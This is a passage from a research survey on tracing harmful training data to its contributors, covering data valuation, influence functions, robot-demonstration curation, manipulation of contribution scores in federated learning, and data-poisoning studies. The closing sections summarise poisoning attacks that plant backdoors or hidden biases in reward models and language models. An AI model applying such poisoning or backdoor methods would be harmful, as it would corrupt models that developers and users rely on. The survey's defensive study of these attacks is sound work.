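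Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on three datasets with mislabelled examples, checking the lowest-valued examples first. It found the wrong labels with the fewest checks. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one of the three models and about as well as random checking with the other two. Later variants are designed to give steadier scores. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) describes one, based on a related measure called the Banzhaf value, that is more robust to differences between training runs.

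Ghorbani and Zou also scored whole data sources, using 22 British health centres whose patient records trained a model to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this unusual population explains the negative value. Nobody had sabotaged the data, so a negative value is evidence that data are harmful for a given test, but not that anyone intended harm.

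### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining even a few dozen times is impractical for a large model. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of each example from a single trained model. The influence of a training example z on a trusted example v is

−∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L(z) and L(v) are the model's losses, which measure how badly it does on z and on v.
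- ∇L(z) and ∇L(v) are gradients, lists of how fast each loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The symbol ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the product is a single number.

The formula estimates how the loss on v would change if z counted slightly more in training. Adding weight ε to z moves the best-fitting parameters by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying that movement by ∇L(v) gives the change in the loss on v, and dividing by ε gives the influence. A positive influence means z makes the model worse on the trusted example v. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on v is minus the influence divided by n.

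Suppose a model has one parameter, how long to wait for the soup, and the loss is half the squared error. Nine honest cooks each supply one example with the correct wait of 20 steps, and a saboteur supplies one with 30. The best fit is the average, 21, and H is 1. On a trusted example of 20 steps, the gradient is 21 − 20 = 1. The saboteur's gradient is 21 − 30 = −9, so the saboteur's influence is −(1 × −9) = 9. Each honest cook's influence is −(1 × 1) = −1.

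The analyst scores a contributor by adding up the influences of all that person's examples. The total estimates the effect of all their data, while the average per example measures quality more fairly when some people contribute far more than others.

The ten scores in the example add up to zero. This always happens when training has reached the exact minimum of the average loss, because the training gradients then sum to zero. As with Exchange Values, even a pool of only good contributors will therefore usually include some whose scores look harmful.

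In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used influence functions to estimate how the crowdworkers who wrote sentences for MultiNLI affected a model. MultiNLI has 392,702 examples for teaching a model to judge whether one sentence agrees with another. The correlation between workers' estimated and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others, so a worker's apparent harm depended partly on the choice of test data.

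### When the group is large

The influence formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in the weight given to data, and the analyst extrapolates from it to complete removal. The extrapolation is usually small for one example among thousands, but it can be very large for a contributor or a gang that supplied much of the data. The table extends the soup example to more saboteurs, keeping the total at ten cooks.

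| Saboteurs | Wait learned | Estimated change if all saboteurs are removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 steps | −0.9 | −1 |
| 5 | 25 steps | −2.5 | −5 |
| 9 | 29 steps | −0.9 | −9 |

The estimate is the same for one saboteur as for nine. When saboteurs dominate, the model fits their data well, so the gradients on that data are small and each example seems to have little effect. The calculation also keeps the old value of H, although removing a large group changes the curvature of the loss.

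Koh and colleagues measured this error on five datasets, using simple classifiers and 1,700 groups per dataset. Each group contained 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and the researchers built most groups from similar examples so that removing one would change the model substantially. The estimates were generally smaller than the actual effects, often much smaller, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Influence scores may therefore be a good guide to which demonstrators to investigate first, but they may poorly predict how much the model would gain from removing those demonstrators' data.

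Even the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct in general. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the estimate had the wrong sign for some groups. Their experiments also covered groups of at most a quarter of the data, whereas half the users in the SafetyMix tests were trolls.

Influence functions are also harder to apply to neural networks. *TUCO* (2026), which uses them to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots, lists the conditions the formula requires, including smooth losses and an invertible Hessian. Large networks may not meet these conditions, and their Hessians are too big to compute in full. Researchers therefore use approximations and judge them by whether the selected data produce a better model.

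### From a robot's failures back to its demonstrations

The usual influence formula needs a correct answer for each trusted example. A robot's developer cares about whether the task succeeds, and a robot can imitate its demonstrations closely and still fail. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) connects each demonstration directly to success or failure.

They first train a robot on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. The robot then attempts the task 25 to 100 times, and each trial gets a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration is

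average over trials of (R / T) × Σ I(a′, a)

where T is the number of steps in a trial. The sum pairs every action a′ that the robot took in the trial with every action a in the demonstration. I(a′, a) is an influence function, with the logarithm of the probability of a′ in place of the loss on v. It estimates how much more likely the robot would have been to take action a′ if a had counted more in training.

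A demonstration gains points for encouraging what the robot did in successful trials and loses points for encouraging what it did in failed ones. Here, unlike in the soup example, a negative score means harm. For example, if we leave out the division by T, a demonstration whose influences add up to 0.5 in one successful trial and 2 in one failed trial scores (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75. A standard result from reinforcement learning justifies multiplying by R, because changing the robot's program affects the outcome only by changing how likely each action is.

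The developer then removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and trains again. CUPID can also choose which new demonstrations to add.

Every demonstration in the experiments had completed its task, so a filter that kept only successful recordings would have removed nothing. Three tasks used a real robot arm:

- **Tying a rope.** The 160 demonstrations came in four levels of quality, and the weaker ones included uneven progress and repeated attempts. CUPID raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and choosing new ones.
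- **Tucking a box under a shelf.** In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the box, and in 40 the operator picked it up first. The researchers then secretly shifted the weight inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. A robot trained on everything failed every trial. After selection by CUPID, success rose to between 84% and 88%.
- **Taking a book from a shelf.** The robot had to pull upwards if another book lay on top of its target and sideways otherwise. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the sideways pull, and the robot learned to rely on the background. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%.

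Each success rate came from 25 trials. On the book task, successes rose from 11 to 21, a gain of more than three standard errors, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The box task is especially relevant to sabotage because all the trials available to CUPID were failures. CUPID reduced the weight of the sliding demonstrations because they had led to those failures. A rival method needs both successful and failed trials to compare, so it could not run. But the people who slid the box had done nothing wrong, and their demonstrations became harmful only when the test conditions changed.

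In simulation, Agia and colleagues used RoboMimic, a benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task and human ratings of their quality. On a difficult two-armed task, a version of CUPID that also penalised erratic influence scores beat a published robot program while using fewer than a third of the demonstrations. On a simple lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough. On a third task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, even those that people had rated as poor. Excluding a low-rated demonstrator may therefore make the robot worse.

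Agia and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method gives no rule for how many demonstrations to remove, so the developer has to decide. It scores each demonstration separately, ignoring interactions, so saboteurs who teach the same error could still mask each other. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the robot. The scores are noisy with few trials, although the ranking settled after 25 to 50 trials on the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest.

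The experiments scored recordings, not the people who made them, and none of the demonstrators was a saboteur. If the data identified each demonstrator across recordings, an analyst could add up each person's scores, but nobody has shown how well that detects deliberate harm.

### Comparing demonstrations with a trusted few

Trials on a real robot take time and may damage equipment. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), contrasts CUPID's use of trial results with DataMIL's reliance on an offline measure. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) also describes an offline method, which scores demonstrations against about ten trusted ones.

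The QoQ method leaves out the Hessian. It calculates the gradient for each action, scales each gradient to length 1, and takes the dot product of a training action's gradient with a trusted action's. The result is near 1 if learning one action would also help the model learn the other, and negative if it would make the model worse at the other. A training action's score is its highest result with any trusted action, and a demonstration's score is the average over its actions.

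The method uses the maximum because a demonstration contains many kinds of movement. Suppose a training action that shows a good grasp matches a trusted grasp at 0.9 and three unrelated trusted movements at −0.3 each. Its average is 0 and its maximum is 0.9. A vague action that matches all four at 0.1 would have a higher average but a lower maximum.

Using the maximum can also hide sabotage. An action that matched one trusted movement at 0.9 and strongly opposed the other three would still score 0.9, because QoQ measures how useful an action is at its best and the score leaves out the harm it does elsewhere.

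| Test | Demonstrations | Successful share of data kept: QoQ | Best rival | Robot's success: QoQ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated can | 100 successful, 100 failed | 99.4% | 67.8% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Real banana | 60 successful, 40 failed | 83.6% | 67.3% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

These are large gains over methods that look for similar-looking recordings. However, the bad demonstrations were all failures, so a developer with a record of each demonstration's outcome could have removed them without this method. The researchers also set the number of demonstrations QoQ kept to the true number of successes. CUPID's problem was harder in that all its demonstrations had succeeded, so their outcomes could not be used to filter them.

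Lee and colleagues argue that CUPID's approach, applied only to successful trials, amounts to summing influence over all the trusted actions. On the banana task, replacing QoQ's maximum with an average made the selection less accurate and lowered the robot's success rate. This comparison changed one part of QoQ and did not test the full CUPID method, which also uses failed trials.

They also compared selecting whole demonstrations with selecting single actions. Selecting single actions gave worse results because the method picked many similar grasping moments and discarded much of the reaching before them. This supports judging units larger than single examples, but because QoQ selects whole demonstrations, it cannot keep only the good part of a mixed one.

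### Finding biased preference labels

Influence functions can also trace a reward model's errors to the choices that trained it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made two biased versions of a set of 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They reversed 6.56% of the choices in one version to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in the other to favour the more flattering one. They then trained a reward model on each version and estimated how much each choice raised the model's loss on a trusted set.

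Each trusted set was specific to one suspected bias. To find the bias towards length, the researchers used 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was the shorter one. For flattery, they used 171 comparisons in which the better answer was the less flattering one. In further tests, about 50 trusted comparisons gave most of the benefit.

They measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing scores 0.5.

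| Detector | Bias towards length | Bias towards flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from trusted examples | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest trusted examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The influence scores also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false-alarm rate. The margin over GPT-4o was 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for flattery. Both models date from 2024, and current ones might do better.

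A score of 0.8 is still too weak for judging single labels. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the detector had to flag about a third of the untouched ones. It flagged roughly 790 reversed labels and 4,700 untouched ones, so only one flagged label in seven had been reversed.

Pooling scores by annotator could help a great deal. Min and colleagues did not try it, because they spread the reversed labels over the dataset without assigning them to particular people. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between reversed and untouched labels. Over 25 labels, the average score of an annotator who reversed every choice would then differ from an honest annotator's by about six standard errors. For an annotator who reversed one choice in ten, the difference would be only 0.6 standard errors.

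Some of the extra flagged labels were mistakes in the original data. When the researchers ran the method on the unaltered dataset, four people checked the 100 choices that the length test rated most suspicious. They judged 47 wrong and 38 right. Of 100 random choices, they judged 13 wrong. Two of the four were study authors, but none of the four could see the original labels.

The trusted set largely determines what counts as a mistake. When the better answers in that set were the longer ones, detection of length bias fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the method treated the biased labels as helpful. When the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset, detection fell to 0.620.

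Correcting the flagged labels can also go too far. Reversing the most suspicious 9.84% raised the reward model's accuracy on the short-answer set from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% it reached with the original labels. But on comparisons where the longer answer was better, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Min and colleagues suggest that the correction removed biases already present in the original data. The lower accuracy on the other comparisons suggests that it also reversed some sound choices that favoured long answers.

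### What the methods need besides outcomes

All of these methods need the contributions themselves, and most need much more. A log of who took part and how things turned out is not enough for any of them.

| Method | Source of the verdict | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Trusted test data | Retraining once or more per contributor |
| Data Shapley | Trusted test data | Retraining on many mixtures |
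| Influence on preferences | About 50 or more trusted comparisons | Gradients from the trained model |
| CUPID | Success or failure in 25 to 100 new trials | Gradients, and a robot to run the trials |
| QoQ | About 10 to 20 trusted demonstrations | Gradients from the trained model |

A customer who can only query a finished model cannot compute its gradients, so the last three methods are mainly for developers. CUPID comes closest to using outcomes alone, but those outcomes come from the trained robot, not the original demonstrators. An analyst can therefore use it on old recordings without contacting anyone who made them.

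Some researchers are trying to reduce these demands. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) notes that methods such as QoQ can measure a demonstration's effect only after training on it or running the robot, and proposes a score that requires no such training. *Delta-Influence* (2024) needs only one test example known to be affected by the poisoning to search for the poisoned examples, but someone has to notice the damage first.

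Methods that estimate the effect of removing one example can fail when several saboteurs mask each other's effects. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a test in which only two of 20 poisoned images were among the 190 with the highest influence scores. Actually retraining the model without an example did little better, because removing a single poisoned image often changed the result barely more than removing a correct one.

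Trusted data may be the hardest requirement to meet when contributors are anonymous. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that many developers train entirely on data from untrusted sources, and that one poisoned example in the supposedly clean set was enough to defeat a leading detector. In the soup example, if the one trusted recording came from the saboteur, who waits 30 steps, each honest cook would have an influence of 9, which marks their data as harmful. The saboteur would have an influence of −81 and look like the most valuable contributor.

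## Can a contributor inflate its own score or lower someone else's?

A saboteur who gets a recording into the trusted set changes the standard for everyone else, but that takes luck or inside access. Contributors have easier ways to distort a contribution score. Once a company uses these scores to set pay or decide whose data to copy, even people who mean no harm have a reason to distort them.

### Registering twice

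Suppose two sellers hold the same information, and a model trained on either copy, or on both, is worth 12. Whoever joins first adds 12 and the other adds nothing, so each seller has a Shapley Value of 6. One seller then registers a second account with the same data, which leaves the model's worth at 12. Each of the three accounts is equally likely to come first, so each gets 4. The seller with two accounts now collects 8, while the honest seller's value falls from 6 to 4.

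*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses a case like this to argue that Shapley's fairness conditions are not enough for goods that anyone can copy. The conditions guarantee equal treatment only between accounts, even when one person holds several. Leave-one-out would not help, because it gives every copy a score of zero, including the honest seller's.

The gain from copying extends beyond this example. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that making one copy never lowers a player's total Shapley value, provided that data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. The first of the player's two accounts to arrive tends to come earlier than a single account would, when the group is small and new data add the most. In their three-player example, one player adds 3 on average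 when starting a group, 2 when joining one other player and 1 when joining both. With one copy, that player's total Shapley value rises from 2 to 2.33.

The Banzhaf value removes this gain. It weights every possible group equally, rather than every group size. In the three-player example, the copying player's total stays at 2 after one copy and falls to 1.5 after two. In the two-seller example, the copier keeps a total of 6, with 3 for each account, but the honest seller's value still falls from 6 to 3. If the buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to these values, the copier still gets two-thirds of it.

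*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested the effect of copying data, using images of handwritten digits. One party held zeros and eights, and the other held twos and eights and made up to four copies of its data. When the score used the model's accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley Value rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. A redesigned measure of the model's worth kept the two equal. *A Marketplace for Data* reduces the payment for data that resemble other data. This discourages copying, but it also penalises honest sellers whose data happen to be similar.

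A contributor can also gain without copying anything. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which one owner splits a dataset among several accounts. Suppose the first example in a training set is worth 8, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1, and two sellers hold two examples each. If the scorer treats each seller as one player, both get 7.5. If one seller registers each example separately, that seller's accounts get 8 in total and the other seller gets 7.

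To remedy this, Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley Value for each example and add up the values of each owner's examples. Each example is then worth 3.75, and each seller gets 7.5 however many accounts they use. This stops gains from splitting but not from copying, because a copied example counts as a new one. The seller who copied data in the first case would still collect 8 of the 12.

A saboteur can spread blame across extra accounts. In the earlier Data Shapley example, a lone saboteur would score −20, but ten accounts teaching the same error would score only −2 each, so a developer who removes only accounts below −5 would keep all ten.

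Splitting games across accounts also shortens each account's record in a team log. In the earlier pool of cooks, about one in six saboteurs passed a threshold of −2 with ten games on one account. If saboteurs spread the same ten games over five accounts, about a third of the accounts pass.

### Forecasting the shared model

Most tests of other manipulations come from federated learning, in which several clients, such as banks or hospitals, train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on private data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and may also score each client to divide a reward. A client has much more freedom to cheat than a demonstrator because it sees the shared model in every round and can send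 back any list of numbers.

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits the tendency of scores to favour updates that resemble the combined result. The attacking client uses the shared model's past changes to predict its next change, then submits that prediction instead of learning from its own data. Because the combined update draws on everyone's data, a good prediction looks like the work of a client with excellent data.

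The attack worked against five contribution measures. Two compare the direction of a client's update with that of the combined update, and one tests the client's own model on validation data held by the server. The other two are a Shapley score and leave-one-out. The attacker knew which measure the server used, but had no access to the validation data or to other clients' data.

In most tests, the attacker was the client that would have scored lowest of ten if it had been honest. On one image-recognition task, it rose from last place to second. In another test of two measures, with 10, 20 or 50 clients, the attacker came first in 14 of 18 settings. Honest training took 7 to 271 times as much computation as the attack.

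The attack did little harm to the shared model. Xu and colleagues report that its accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, but their figures include a drop of 1.4 percentage points compared with honest training. When clients held examples of different numbers of classes, accuracy rose in 12 of 15 tests, once from 79.4% to 83.2%. This is probably because the prediction, built from other clients' work, was better than anything the attacker could have learned from its own poor data.

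The researchers tried random guessing and five other countermeasures, which looked for updates that were unusually different from the rest or unusually similar to one another. None of the five found the attacker in more than 3.3% of rounds, even though the server knew how many attackers there were. Picking one of the ten clients at random found it in 10%. A prediction of the combined update lies close to the middle of the group, so a detector that looks for outliers tends to flag honest clients with unusual data.

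### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, compared an attack that raises the attacker's own score with one that lowers a chosen rival's. They used five clients and repeated every experiment ten times. They scored the clients with leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley, a fast estimate of the Shapley value. Both measure how much a client improves the model's results on the server's validation data.

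| | Raising one's own score | Lowering a rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data needed | All of it | 1% to 3% |
| Attacker's own score | Rose | Fell by more than the rival's |
| Shared model | Improved | Got much worse when the attack was repeated |

In both attacks, the attacker also saw the other clients' updates before sending its own. Pejo and colleagues call this a hypothetical worst case, but it could happen if the attacker ran the server or intercepted its messages.

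Self-promotion works because any update that improves results on the validation data raises the score, so the attacker fits its update directly to those data. In a test on predicting people's incomes, when clients had similar data, the attacker's Shapley-type score rose by an average of 103% in the third round, and its leave-one-out score rose by 214%. The increases were statistically significant in all but one comparison.

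Pejo and colleagues question whether this is an attack, since the client did provide a better update by the agreed measure and arguably deserves the higher score. However, the client trained on the same data that the server used to measure the improvement, so the model may be no better on new data.

The second attack works because a client's contribution depends on what the other clients supply. The attacker can change its own update to make the rival's update less useful to the group. This worked best when the rival's data were distinctive. When all the clients had similar income data, it was hard to harm only one of them, and most of the changes in contribution were small enough to be due to chance.

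A credit-seeker has little reason to lower a rival's score when doing so lowers its own this much, but a saboteur who wants an honest contributor excluded might accept the loss. The kitchen has a similar trade-off, because a player who spoils a game lowers both players' averages. A saboteur can avoid this trade-off by using a disposable second account. If the saboteur uses it to spoil five of a rival's 20 games by 10 points each, the rival's average falls by 2.5 points and the average of the saboteur's main account doesn't change.

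Pejo and colleagues argue that the server could detect repeated attacks on a rival simply by monitoring the model's performance. But this would not show which client was responsible.

### A saboteur that results-based scores missed

Pejo and colleagues also tested whether contribution scores could expose a client that damaged the model without trying to manipulate its score. In one version, the hostile client trained on wrong labels. The table compares a Shapley-type score, based on results, with a score based on the direction of each client's update. The five clients' scores add up to 1, so an equal share would be 0.2.

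| Method of combining updates | Direction score: hostile client | Direction score: honest clients | Shapley-type score: hostile client | Shapley-type score: honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.191 to 0.222 |
| Krum | 0.173 | 0.200 to 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.194 to 0.207 |
| Zeno | 0.172 | 0.206 to 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.186 to 0.209 |

The direction score ranked the hostile client last every time, both here and when the client reversed the direction of its update. The Shapley-type score never ranked it last in the wrong-label tests, and under Zeno it ranked the hostile client first. The Shapley-type scores varied by about 0.04 between repetitions, so the differences between clients are no larger than chance would produce and are little help in identifying the hostile one.

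Krum and Zeno are "robust" methods of combining updates, designed to limit the damage from hostile clients. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Zeno drops those that do worst on trusted data. Pejo and colleagues suggest that this protection can raise the attacker's score. If the server filters out most of the harm, a score based on results will reflect little of it, which leaves less evidence against the saboteur.

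The direction score has a different weakness. A client scores higher by agreeing with the combined update, even when that update is bad. In another test, the share of randomly assigned labels rose in equal steps from 0% for the first client to 100% for the fifth. The direction score ranked the clients correctly under plain averaging, from 0.215 for the cleanest data to 0.173 for the noisiest, but under Krum the two clients with the noisiest data scored highest. A client using ACE could also fool two direction-based measures by submitting updates that agreed with the group. Such measures can catch a crude saboteur, but a client that knows how they work can avoid detection. They also require access to the updates, so they are not outcome-only.

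### Making examples look influential

A contributor to an offline log can send only recordings or labels, not arbitrary updates. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers with a similar limitation, who could make only small changes to real examples. In its scenario, a developer pays for the 100 training examples with the most influence on each test item.

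One attack exploits the tendency of unusual examples to have more influence than typical ones. The attacker slightly alters images or text so that an earlier version of the developer's model performs worse on them, but keeps the correct labels. This raised the attacker's payments by 85% to 543%. The paper reports "inflation" of 185% to 643%, but those figures are the new payments as a percentage of the old. In the most successful test, the attacker supplied about 1% of the training images, and its share of the payments rose from 1% to 6.3%. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

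In a second attack, the attacker does not need access to the developer's model but knows how the developer trains it and what kind of data it uses. The attacker trains imitation models and uses them to choose the alterations. Payments rose to between 206% and 456% of their earlier level. Both attacks worked against influence functions, Data Shapley, and TRAK, a faster method of estimating influence.

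These attackers chose not to falsify labels because a wrong label is easier to notice and usually harms the model, which could give the example a negative score. An attacker who wants credit therefore needs different data from one who wants to sabotage the model, at least when the score measures harm correctly.

Wang and colleagues' attacks depend on repeated data collection. The attacker learns from the first round and alters the data for the second, while most of the training set stays the same. Someone who contributes only once, before any model exists, has much less information, but could still guess that unusual recordings will score well. A company that adds to its demonstrations every few months would give contributors the repeated rounds these attacks require.

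The person who calculates the scores can also manipulate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes an attacker who trains the model and works with some of the data sellers. The attacker leaves the data unchanged but trains a slightly different model in which a chosen example has more influence. On three image datasets, this moved the example to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts and reduced accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

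Examples with extremely high or low scores were the easiest to promote, so a colluding developer could make some of the data that looked most harmful appear the most valuable. But the tests used simple classifiers, and Yadav and colleagues prove that certain examples cannot be promoted with any such classifier. To defend against the attack, they suggest requiring a cryptographic proof of honest training, or checking whether the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes.

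### Earned credit as cover

The manipulations in ACE and the self-promotion attack are meant to earn a larger reward, and they sometimes improved the model. A saboteur could instead use credit to keep its access while occasionally doing harm.

Suppose a saboteur adds 1 point to the team's score in each of 95 games and lowers it by 10 points in each of five others. The saboteur's average contribution is (95 − 50) / 100 = +0.45, higher than that of an honest but weak player who adds 0.3 points in every game. The saboteur could spoil nine games in 100 and still average just above zero.

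The score in this example correctly measures the saboteur's average effect, so the saboteur has not manipulated it. The developer would be wrong to treat a positive average as proof that every recording is safe to copy. The distribution of results might reveal more. The five bad games are 11 points below the player's usual contribution, which would stand out if chance typically moved the score by 2 points, but not if it typically moved the score by 12. Even then, the developer could not tell from the log which of the two players had spoiled the games, as with T and s.

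Inflated credit lets a saboteur spoil more games before their average falls to zero. If the same player chose strong partners and appeared to add 2 points in each good game, they could spoil almost one game in six.

A contributor can also score well on one measure while harming the model on another. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored clients on four properties of the shared model: accuracy, fairness between groups of people, stability when random noise is added to the input, and resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The four scores were largely unrelated. Some clients that improved accuracy made the model worse in other ways, so a saboteur could in principle earn credit for accuracy while making the model less fair or easier to fool.

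None of these experiments tested an attacker who earned credit in order to sabotage later. The DART simulation came closest because its malicious agents first earned trust, but that system did not rely on results alone. How often a score based only on results would catch such an attacker remains unknown.

### Which defences help

Verified identity is the most direct defence against duplicate accounts. If each person can have only one account, nobody can copy or split data across accounts for extra credit, spread blame among them, or attack rivals from a disposable one. But the black market in crowdwork accounts suggests that checking identity at registration is not enough, because somebody else may do the work later. Verification also doesn't stop someone from cheating for credit with a single account.

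An analyst with an old log cannot verify anyone's identity, and participation records give only weak clues about whether two accounts belong to the same person. One person's two accounts would normally never play each other, but most pairs of honest players never meet either. With 100 players and 500 two-player games, about 90% or more of the possible pairs have no game together.

Duplication-resistant scores are useful when identities are uncertain. Lee and colleagues' method handles splitting, and the Banzhaf value keeps a contributor from raising its own total by copying. But neither detects harmful data or prevents a saboteur from hiding behind a good average.

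Keeping the validation data secret would block Pejo and colleagues' self-promotion attack, which needed the whole set. It would protect less well against their attack on a rival, which needed only 1% to 3% of the data. ACE and the attacks by Wang and colleagues did not need the server's validation data. Yadav and colleagues' attack also worked to some extent when someone else calculated the scores with unfamiliar test data, especially when the attacker aimed for a place near the top rather than first place.

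Random grouping matters most for team scores. In the earlier pool of cooks, a good partner adds 5 points and a random one adds 3 on average, so a player who could always choose a good partner would gain 2 points per game without cooking any better. Random grouping removes this advantage and makes rivals harder to target. In a pool of 100, a player would meet a given rival in about one in 99 games. Random grouping has no effect on a saboteur who behaves well in most games, whoever the partner is.

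The analyst cannot randomise the grouping after the games have taken place, and can only adjust for partners' strength, as Bonhomme's additive model does. An advantage of old logs over federated learning is that the analyst can choose the score after the contributors have finished, so contributors cannot tailor their behaviour to it. They may, however, have tailored their behaviour to whatever determined their pay at the time.

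## What sabotage do outcomes miss, and what can limit the harm?

A saboteur does not need to manipulate its contribution score if its harm never affects the outcomes used to compute that score. It could cook as well as anyone in every recorded game, and its Exchange Value, even if estimated without error, would match a good player's.

Some harm appears only in situations that are missing from the log. For example, Dee might be a program that blocks the counter only in kitchens with one pot, while every recorded game has two. A model cloned from Dee cannot copy the blocking because it was never recorded. In a one-pot kitchen, the model will instead extrapolate from what Dee did in kitchens with two pots.

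Other harm does not affect the outcome score. If Dee leaves the stove on after each game, the soup count does not change, but a model that copies Dee learns to leave the stove on.

Data like the sliding demonstrations in Agia and colleagues' box task can also be harmless in the setting where people collected them but mislead the model elsewhere. A saboteur who knew where the robot would work could deliberately supply demonstrations with the same effect.

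### Why more games do not help

An outcome-only test uses participation records and scores to produce a list of suspects. It cannot distinguish a saboteur from an honest player of equal skill if each of the saboteur's games would have had the same score with the honest player instead, because the test's input is the same in both cases. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest players will also flag 5% of these saboteurs, which is no better than picking names at random.

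The argument still holds when scores vary by chance, provided that sabotage leaves the probability of each score unchanged. A longer log does not help, because it records none of the damage. In the case of T and s, the log did record the damage, and the difficulty was deciding whom to blame.

The argument applies only to the outcomes in the log. The trained model's performance is a separate outcome, and a developer who tests the model in the right situations may discover the harm, but not which demonstrator caused it.

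### What the poisoning experiments found

Most of the evidence comes from research on "poisoning", supplying or altering training data to harm a model. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from fixed records of actions and rewards. Small changes to 1% of the data lowered the agents' performance by up to 90%, and existing detection methods missed the changes. A developer would notice such a collapse when first testing the agents, but not from the records alone.

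*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports harm that ordinary trials would also miss. The researchers altered about 2.3% of the data used to train a simulated racing car, without changing any recorded action. On ordinary laps the car scored 839, compared with 841 for a car trained on clean data. In the situation the researchers had prepared for, it took the action they had chosen 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the car trained on clean data.

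Results for preference data are similar. Random swaps barely affect a reward model's pairwise accuracy, and targeted ones can leave it unchanged. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) reports that with 0.5% of the data poisoned, a reward model's accuracy was 74.5% on ordinary comparisons, slightly above the clean model's 73.1%. Accuracy on the targeted comparisons fell from 73.3% to 42.5%.

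A year later, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) examined language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant behaviour that appeared only under a chosen condition, whereas making a model worse in general took about 25%. In that study, the sabotage that ordinary outcomes were least likely to reveal also required the least poisoned data. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, 1% of the data was enough to cause a general collapse. One person could supply 0.5% or 1% of a dataset, since 100 contributors who supply equal amounts each supply 1%.

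*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured score can miss harm. It trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, with a small share of the labels reversed. The models' scores on a safety test fell substantially, but their scores for ordinary chat hardly changed, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the harm.

Inspecting the data may not help either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created harmless-looking training questions and answers that gave a language model a hidden bias in favour of a particular politician, country or religion. They tried 11 defences that filtered or rewrote the data. None reliably prevented the bias, including those that used a full description of the attack. Audits of the trained model sometimes revealed it.

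The outcome scores may themselves be false. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that someone who can rewrite the rewards in a multi-agent log can steer all the agents towards chosen behaviour, sometimes with far less tampering than attacking each agent separately would require. Their attacker is an outsider with access to the whole dataset, and the proof requires a log that covers every combination of situation and joint action. They knew of no defence for this setting at the time.

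### How realistic the threat is

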